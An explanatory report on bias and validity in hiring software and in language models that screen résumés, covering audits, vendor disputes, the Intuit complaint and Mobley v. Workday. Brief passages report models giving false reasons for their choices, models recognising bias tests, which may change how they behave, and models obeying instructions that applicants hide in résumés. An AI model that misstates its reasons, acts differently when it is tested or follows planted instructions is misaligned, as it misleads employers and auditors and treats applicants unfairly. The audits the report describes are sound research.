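The managers hired fewer of the people whose résumés contained "women's", so the model gives the word a negative weight. If the developers delete the word, "executed" still has a positive weight, because it is more common among men and the managers preferred men. The gap for that word is only about two percentage points, but a model that uses tens of thousands of terms can combine many such hints, including colleges, sports and hobbies, and come close to identifying an applicant's sex. Deleting more terms would also remove information about skills.

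In this example the bias comes from the managers' decisions. A shortage of women on staff can by itself bias a model if developers train it to find people who resemble current staff, as pymetrics did. If women make up 20% of the staff but half of the comparison group, anything typical of women's résumés will be rarer among staff than in the comparison group. The model will score applicants lower for it even if the managers always hired fairly.

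Dastin does not report which outcome Amazon's models predicted. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That is a little too strong, because developers can compare the ratings of men and women and adjust the model. But they need to know the applicants' sex to do so, and many vendors promise to remove that information.

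In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) object to that promise on broader grounds, arguing that race and gender are systems of power, not separate attributes that a company can strip from a person's data. They studied how three vendors, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, marketed their software but did not test it, so their evidence concerns the companies' claims. The résumé example supports a narrower version of their point, since removing a gender label does not undo gender's effects on where people studied or how they describe their work.

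### Unfair scores and invalid scores

A hiring score is unfair if it disadvantages a group without good reason, and invalid if it does not measure what it is meant to measure. Amazon's models apparently had both faults, but a score can have one without the other. A lottery, for example, would treat men and women equally but provide no information about any applicant.

Reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested whether irrelevant factors affected the scores produced by software from Retorio, a Munich start-up. The software analyses videos of applicants and scores them on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the reporters produced several hundred clips and changed only one factor in each comparison. An actress answered the interview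 questions in different outfits, always with the same words and manner, and producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people.

According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the actress scored as less conscientious in glasses and much less neurotic in a headscarf. An Asian participant scored as much more conscientious and much less neurotic in front of a bookshelf or art than in front of a plain wall. When the reporters darkened a video of a Black woman, she scored as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changing the sound made little difference, although Retorio said its software also analysed voices.

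A bookshelf has no bearing on how well anyone does a job, so a score that depends on one is not a valid measure for any applicant. It may also be unfair if some groups are less likely to have a bright, book-lined room to sit in. The headscarf result shows that a score can be invalid without putting the applicant at a disadvantage. Employers usually prefer low neuroticism, so the change probably helped the applicant.

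Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, Retorio co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said he did not know the details of the reporters' method and that the product assists recruiters and is "not an automatic filter". The first reply fits how the company built its model, which bases personality profiles on how people appear to observers instead of how they describe themselves. If observers think people with bookshelves look conscientious, a model that accurately predicts those impressions will give those people higher scores.

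This weakens Retorio's claim, in a template message for clients' staff, that viewing applicants through the eyes of several thousand recruiters would help to eliminate discrimination. A prejudice that most recruiters share would remain, just as one that most judges share would remain in their average sentences.

### German answers and an English score

The MIT Technology Review article also describes the magazine's own test of two interview products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. The journalists posted a fake vacancy for an office administrator and researcher and chose the traits of an ideal candidate. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, then applied. In a normal phone interview with Curious Thing, she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competence. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, the science of measuring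 mental traits. The software gave her 6 out of 9 for English, and gave the same score when she repeated the test.

MyInterview scored her German reading as a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. Its transcript rendered the German as meaningless English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred her personality traits from her voice rather than her words. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, said intonation is not a reliable sign of personality. Han Xu, Curious Thing's chief technology officer, said nobody had tested that company's system in German before and called the result extremely valuable.

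A single applicant speaking the wrong language cannot show how accurate the products are in ordinary use, and Curious Thing did give her a lower score for German than for English. But a tool that gives someone speaking no English two thirds of the maximum score for English cannot be relied on to distinguish adequate English from poor English. An employer who saw only the score would not have known that she had spoken German.

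### Two tools that predict personality from text

Rhea, Markey and colleagues, including Schellmann, ran a larger test in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022). They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University and submitted the students' résumés and social media profiles to two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both products predict scores for the four DiSC personality traits, which include dominance and steadiness, and Humantic AI also predicts the Big Five traits. Employers can rank candidates by how closely their predicted personalities match an ideal one.

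The researchers tested whether the tools ranked people in the same order when nothing relevant had changed. They left open whether personality predicts good work. They measured stability with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and adopted a standard from psychological testing that requires at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals. The ranges below run from the least stable trait to the most stable.

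| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé's file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Same résumé scored again about a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

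Crystal failed the file-format test on two of its four traits. Two students' steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60 out of 100 when Crystal read a PDF instead of plain text, while two others' scores roughly halved. The median score barely changed, so a check of average scores would have missed the problem. Humantic AI passed, but its test was easier because the researchers compared PDFs with Word files instead of plain text.

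Humantic AI had trouble with links because of how it handled résumés that contained both a LinkedIn link and an email address. The software took information from LinkedIn and reused the resulting profile whenever that address appeared again. In one case it attached a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

The low correlations between scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles are weaker evidence of a fault than the file-format result, because the two documents contain different text and the Humantic AI figures for this comparison come from only 27 people. They still matter because both vendors let employers compare a candidate scored from a résumé with one scored from LinkedIn. In the file-format test, the words were the same. Crystal scored the two versions four months apart, but its scores were perfectly repeatable over a month,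 so a change in the software is an unlikely explanation.

Stability is also only a minimum requirement. A tool that ranked people by the length of their surnames would be stable but useless for hiring. Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal 80%, but neither explained in detail how it had tested this. The publisher of DiSC does not recommend using the scores to screen applicants. A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its data.

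### HireVue drops facial analysis

HireVue, a leading American vendor of video interviews, used to score applicants' facial expressions along with their answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, calling the methods unproven, invasive and prone to bias. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video and could reveal traits such as "emotional intelligence". About a year after the complaint, in January 2021, HireVue announced that it would no longer rely on facial analysis (EPIC, 2021).

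HireVue had stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company said visual data added little once its language analysis had improved. Its chief data scientist told Fortune (2021) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, then chief executive, said this contribution wasn't worth the concerns about bias. These are the company's own figures for how much the data improved predictions overall. Data that adds almost nothing to overall accuracy can still raise or lower individual applicants' scores.

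HireVue also published the conclusion of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors had examined only one assessment for early-career candidates, so the conclusion covers more than they tested. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue still analysed applicants' intonation, the kind of data Oswald considers unreliable.

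Applicants have also disputed HireVue results that they could not examine. The AI Incident Database describes three make-up artists at Estée Lauder who had to reapply for their jobs and then lost them, partly because of a scored HireVue interview. They reportedly never received an adequate explanation, and they settled out of court in 2022.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On March 19, 2025, the ACLU filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The complaint named the vendor as well as the employer, which raised the question of whether a vendor can be held liable, also central to Mobley v. Workday. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) identifies the applicant as D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked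 at Intuit for several years, with good feedback and annual bonuses, when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager and had to take a HireVue video interview.

The complaint makes two main allegations. One concerns access to the questions. Intuit allegedly refused D.K.'s request for captions written by a person, according to HR Dive. Many of the questions had no subtitles even though Intuit had told her they would, according to *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by Public Justice, a legal group that also represents her. The other allegation is that HireVue's software transcribes spoken answers and then analyses the transcript, but cannot accurately transcribe a deaf accent. After rejecting D.K., Intuit advised her in feedback to "practice active listening". She later wrote, in an account published by the ACLU of Florida, that the people interpreting the results "didn't understand the realities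 of Deaf communication".

If the transcription allegation is true, the fault differs from Retorio's. A bookshelf is irrelevant for every applicant, but a transcript may be a reasonable basis for scoring most applicants and useless for scoring a Deaf applicant. Her score would be unfair because it was invalid for her, and a high average accuracy could hide this.

Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the claim about biased scoring fails, but the claim about captions does not depend on AI and could still succeed. D.K. could not tell from the interview itself whether an algorithm had scored her, so that fact is in dispute.

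The agencies can investigate, try to negotiate a settlement or issue a letter that allows D.K. to sue, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Public Justice lists no outcome, and the allegations remain unproven.

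## Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to judge résumés, without first training software on their past hires as Amazon did. Researchers have tested how these models treat applicants of different races, sexes and ages, using a method that economists developed to detect discrimination by human recruiters. One older model favoured white-sounding names, as human employers do on average, while most newer models slightly favour Black-sounding names or show no clear gap. Many models also favour younger applicants, and their choices can depend on irrelevant details such as the order of the candidates.

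### Discrimination by human employers

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal such as a name, then compare the outcomes. For a well-known audit published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The gap was about 3.2 percentage points, compared with a callback rate of 6.5% for distinctively Black names.

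Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger audit, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The companies differed widely in how much they discriminated (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026, *Monocultural Biases*), so an applicant treated unfairly by one employer could still find others that treated them fairly.

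### A paired test of fourteen models

Gao and colleagues repeated this kind of audit with language models in place of recruiters. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave these results:

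| Outcome for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the white name | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 |

Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap, because two yeses add one callback to each group and two noes add none. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If names had no consistent effect, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would split about evenly. A split of 953 to 443 is far too uneven to be chance.

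None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names.

| Result | Models, with the gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Favoured white names | GPT-3.5-turbo (2.12) |
| Favoured Black names | Llama 3.1 8B (3.01), GLM-5.1 (1.60), DeepSeek V3.1 (1.04), Qwen3.5 (1.04), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.70), Gemma 4 31B (0.67), GPT-4o-mini (0.61) |
| Favoured Black names, but not significantly after correcting for the number of models tested | Grok 4.1 Fast (0.40), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.37) |
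| No clear gap | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models tested favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

These gaps are hard to compare with those of human employers, because the same gap in percentage points is a smaller relative difference when callbacks are common. In the 2004 audit, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for white applicants. If a model selects about half of all candidates, a gap of 2 points means only about 4% more callbacks for the favoured group.

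A model with a small racial gap, or none, could still decide many cases by name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers on 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from changes in post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. This is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023 and did not compare models before and after post-training. Bone and colleagues made that comparison for ten other models. Post-training made the models slightly more favourable to Black applicants on average, but almost all of the change came from two models that had strongly favoured white applicants beforehand. These results suggest that post-training can remove a bias against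 Black applicants, but they are weak evidence that it usually creates a bias in their favour.

### Earlier results

Earlier audits found a less consistent pattern. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often ranked candidates with white-associated names above those with Black-associated names. Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases.

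*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the effect of race depended on sex. Black men received lower scores than white men, while Black women received higher scores than white men. An audit that combined men and women could therefore report a small racial gap even though the model treated Black men worse. Gao and colleagues compare candidates of the same sex, but their headline racial gap averages over men and women.

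### Why audits disagree

Studies of bias in résumé screening disagree partly because researchers ask models for different things. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether they would hire a candidate and what they would pay. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money. Researchers who tested only hiring or only pay would have reached opposite conclusions about which gender the models favored.

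Keita and colleagues studied pay in more detail. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. Five models, again including older ones such as GPT-3.5, estimated a salary for each version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior human resources expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

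Part of this gap came from differences in the descriptions rather than the candidate's sex. The male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female versions used phrases such as "people manager", which an employer could reasonably read as different experience. When the researchers varied the descriptions separately for 300 résumés and four models, the male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role but only one in the expert role. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

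Bias can also depend on whether the model sees one candidate or two. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, describes an earlier study in which models chose women more often when comparing two résumés but treated men and women almost equally when judging résumés one at a time. This could happen if a preference is too weak to change a score. A model might give both candidates 8 out of 10 but choose between them by name when it has to pick one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered wording in the job description may also affect which sex a model favours.

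But comparing candidates does not always produce a bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions and rank groups of four in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was about 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

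The same study raises doubts about simpler audits. When four candidates had identical profiles and differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. These ties do not prove fairness, because the models also ranked candidates equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, 89% of the models' answers described it as a test of bias. Models may behave differently in ordinary use than in a test they can detect, so the researchers also disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications. The models' answers then almost never mentioned a bias test unprompted, and the rankings still showed no significant racial gap.

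Designing a fair comparison is difficult even for careful researchers. Vohra and Ravikiran at first saw a large penalty for Black applicants in one of their follow-up tests, but it disappeared once they accounted for the fact that the Black names had been attached to weaker applications.

Tests with simple prompts may also miss biases that appear with more realistic ones. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

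### Older applicants and rejection by many models

Most of these audits vary names, so they cannot detect bias against older people. Bone and colleagues signalled age with graduation dates. They tested ten models of moderate size, each before and after post-training, on jobs in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates with similar backgrounds, and the researchers varied one candidate's race, sex and age. Younger candidates were 22 to 35 and older ones 45 to 58.

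After post-training, all ten models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. On average, post-training reduced older candidates' chances relative to younger ones by 3.6 points, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Tests on intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3, suggested that the change came mainly from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. This stage also made the model better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job.

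Employers that shared a pymetrics model rejected the same applicants, and employers using different language models may do so too if the models share a bias. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. The number of applicants rejected everywhere depends on whether the employers' decisions are independent:

| | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rejections per applicant | 5 | 5 |
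| Rejected by at least nine employers | 1.1% | 50% |
| Rejected by all ten | 0.1% | 50% |

The 0.1% is one half raised to the tenth power. Each employer is equally selective in both columns, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference. But when all the employers make identical decisions, half the applicants get every interview and the other half get none, however many applications they send. If those decisions are wrong, employers lose too, because they all overlook the same good candidates.

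Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate in most of their runs. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If each model had independently rejected half of the candidates, about 1.1% would have been excluded. After post-training, the rate was 20.1% among older candidates and 14.5% among younger ones.

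Most of the rise is probably not due to bias. The models' decisions became much more similar even after the researchers averaged out the effects of race, sex and age, and qualifications explained more of their choices. If one candidate is clearly worse than the other, ten good recruiters should all reject that candidate. The difference between older and younger candidates is more troubling because their qualifications were the same.

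The experiment may also overstate or understate exclusion in the real labour market. It used short structured profiles instead of full résumés, gave every model the same instructions, and compared each candidate with only one rival. Real employers use different instructions, which could make their decisions less alike, but many may use the same model, which would make them more alike.

### Can the models identify the better candidate?

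Testing whether a model chooses well is hard because people rarely agree on which of two real applicants is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing pairs of candidates in which one had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race or sex. The model could choose a candidate or decline to choose.

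The table shows results for five of the nine models. The ranges cover résumés written by two AI models, and the last column covers software engineering jobs.

| | Chose the better candidate: one extra qualification | Chose the better candidate: three extra qualifications | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
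| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Larger and newer models did better, and models released since then may do better still. For most models, the great majority of errors were failures to choose a candidate, which do less harm than choosing the weaker one if a person then reviews the case. The results for Llama 3.3 70B show why both kinds of test are necessary. It scored 96% on equal pairs, but it also declined to choose in many cases where one candidate was clearly better.

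When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they generally selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some models gave false reasons for their choices, such as "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting.

These pairs are easier than many real decisions because they leave out the trade-offs recruiters often face, such as weighing one candidate's experience against another's education. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real résumés, the models' success rate fell by nine percentage points on average. The test also cannot show whether the chosen candidates would do the job well, because nobody hired them.

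*Can AI Judge You?* tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, removing required qualifications from some and adding preferred ones to others. The models' scores out of 100 reflected these changes better than their yes-or-no decisions did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time, so an employer who saw only the decision would not have known that anything was missing.

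The same score means different things from different models. The score that best separated a model's shortlisted candidates from its rejected ones ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two other models. An employer who changed models but kept a cutoff of 60 could therefore unintentionally make screening stricter or more lenient.

### Order, presentation and hidden instructions

The order in which candidates are listed often affects which one a model chooses, though it should not. In Rozado's experiments, 20 models chose the candidate listed first in 57.2% of comparisons where being chosen was desirable, such as those for promotions, university admissions or loans. None of these comparisons involved résumé screening. The models chose women in 56.4% of the same comparisons, so order mattered about as much as sex. Vohra and Ravikiran also found a small advantage for the candidate listed first.

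*Can AI Judge You?* found the opposite. All four of its models were more likely to choose the stronger résumé when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model or the task, so an employer cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. With two candidates, an employer can balance the effect by running each comparison in both orders, as Bone and colleagues did, but four candidates have 24 possible orders.

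The way a résumé presents a candidate can also affect a language model's decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) varied the presentation of résumés while keeping the candidates' competence the same. Models that judged candidates better were not necessarily more stable. Two simple keyword-matching methods changed their decisions in only 4% and 5% of cases, much less often than the language models, but stability alone does not make them good screeners.

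Models also tend to prefer text written by AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use. Several models rewrote the opening summary of each résumé, and each model then compared its own version with the original. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the researchers found that the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own version than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own version about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

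The three models tested for this chose their own summaries even when human raters preferred the original, so better writing does not fully explain their preference for their own summaries. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

The term "self-preference" is only partly accurate, however. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's, and Llama 3.3 70B had no strong preference. Much of the disadvantage for human-written résumés may therefore come from a general preference for the style of AI-written text. If so, applicants would benefit from using almost any leading model, whichever one the employer uses.

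The researchers tried to reduce the model's preference for AI text by telling it to ignore who had written the text, and by combining its vote with those of smaller models whose preference was weaker. These measures reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

Some applicants also hide instructions to the screening model in their résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* found that models often followed such instructions unless the system clearly separated the résumé from the employer's instructions.

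### Names in generated summaries

A recruiter may use a model to summarize each candidate rather than to make a decision. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether names affect these summaries. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries for résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested one of eight combinations of race and sex. The first three sentences of each summary described the candidate's experience, and the fourth assessed how well it fitted the job.

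The factual sentences changed little with the name. The assessment was usually similar too, but it occasionally changed a great deal. For the same candidate for chief executive, one model wrote about "staff management" under a Black man's name, describing something the candidate had done, but only about "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's.

To see whether such differences mattered, the researchers had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score the candidates from 1 to 10. When the scoring models read the résumés directly, some groups consistently received slightly higher scores than others. When they read only the sentence of assessment, these consistent differences largely disappeared, but individual scores varied more with the name. With a passing score of 6, changing the name changed the result in this share of comparisons:

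| Scored by | Résumé only | Assessment only | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

A check of average scores by group could miss this instability because no group loses consistently. The full summaries were much more stable than the assessments alone, and for GPT-4o-mini they were slightly more stable than the résumés. The factual sentences seem to limit the effect of the assessment, but they do not remove it, since the summaries that differed most in wording still produced more large disagreements than the résumés did.

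Much of the variation came from the model's inconsistency between runs rather than from race or sex. In between 72% and 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the assessment, the assessment was also unstable when the researchers ran the model again with the same name. An employer could therefore find many of the unstable cases without recording anyone's race or sex, by running each résumé twice and having a person review those with different results.

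### What simulated audits miss in real products

A vendor that builds a hiring product on a language model also writes instructions, extracts information from the résumé, chooses a cutoff and decides what the recruiter sees, and each of these choices can change the result. An audit of GPT-5 with a short prompt therefore does not show how a product built on GPT-5 treats applicants. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, and the audits are more informative for those employers. But companies rarely disclose what they use, so nobody knows how common this is.

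Paired audits also miss an important kind of bias because they keep qualifications the same. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment. It would pass the audit because it would treat Emily and Greg identically if both had the gap. But if more women than men take time out of work to care for children, the model would still reject more women. An auditor needs data on actual applicants to detect this disparate impact.

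The effect on hiring also depends on whether recruiters correct a model's mistakes. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. Gao and colleagues mention the lawsuit against Workday as a reason to study bias in automated hiring, but they tested general-purpose models, not Workday's software.

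## Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco, claiming that its hiring software is biased. Employers use the software to collect and screen job applications. Judge Rita Lin has since ruled that a vendor can be liable as the agent of the employers that use its tools, but no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### More than 100 rejections

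Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and that every application failed. One job at Hewlett Packard allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

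Mobley's résumé listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, so it contained proxies for his race and age. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these. His complaint says that Workday's tools also incorporate tests from pymetrics, the vendor Bommasani and colleagues studied.

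The quick rejection is better evidence of automation than of discrimination. Software probably sent the rejection, but it may have been applying a simple rule that the employer set, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence.

A long run of rejections may justify an investigation, but it cannot establish why the applicant was rejected. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, fewer than one in 2,000 people would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance was only 2% each time, because the jobs were competitive or the match was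 weak, 13% of people would be.

### Can a vendor be an employer's agent?

Mobley sued only Workday, not the employers. Lin dismissed his first complaint on January 19, 2024, because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", a type of organisation that federal discrimination law covers. She let him file a new complaint, in which he argued that Workday was the employers' agent (Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). An agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to their control. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination in employment define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

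The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley. It argued that a vendor is an agent if the employer has given it "significant authority to act on the employer's behalf", as quoted in *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

Lin accepted the agency theory on July 12, 2024, focusing on the function that employers had handed over. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer, and Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in both. Lin reasoned that if an employer instead uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program has no part in deciding whom to hire. She found nothing in the statutes that treats handing a decision to software differently from handing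 it to a person.

She also worried that without the agency theory, nobody might be liable. At the hearing, she described a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that employers who did not know about it could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, the rejected graduates would have no one to sue for it. A similar problem arises when an employer blames the software and the vendor blames the employer. The agency theory lets an applicant sue the vendor for its own part in the decision without excusing the employer.

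Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed the disparate-impact claims, which require no intent, to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin decided only that Mobley would have a case if he could prove them.

Agency requires control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules or supervise them as they run. A vendor might therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that an employer needs only the right of control, even if it rarely uses it. Employers keep that right because they can reconfigure features, switch them off, override individual results or end the contract.

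This reply is persuasive. The more Workday stresses that its customers control the software, the better Workday fits this part of the definition of an agent. Its best defence is instead to prove that the software only applied employers' own criteria, like the spreadsheet in Lin's example.

### Workday's defence and the age collective

Workday says that its software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Its Candidate Skills Match feature uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, then shows the employer a rating of strong, good, fair or low. Customers can turn the feature off or ignore its results. In a statement to HR Dive (2026), Workday also said that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That does not answer a disparate-impact claim, because a tool can still disadvantage a group through proxies for those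 traits.

In 2025, Mobley and four other applicants over 40 asked the court to let them notify people who might join the age claim. Judge Lin agreed on May 16 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Each person must opt in to join a collective action. Preliminary certification requires only plausible allegations that the members are in a similar position, and it only allows the plaintiffs to send notices.

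The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so the collective would have no members. Judge Lin answered that a "low" match score sent to an employer could count as a denied recommendation even if a person made the final decision.

Workday also argued that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin limited the collective to people whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. She held that statistics could show the system's overall effect even if the effect varied between employers. She added that an unfair process can harm applicants by making them compete on unequal terms, even if they would not have been hired anyway. Their qualifications could still affect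 their right to damages.

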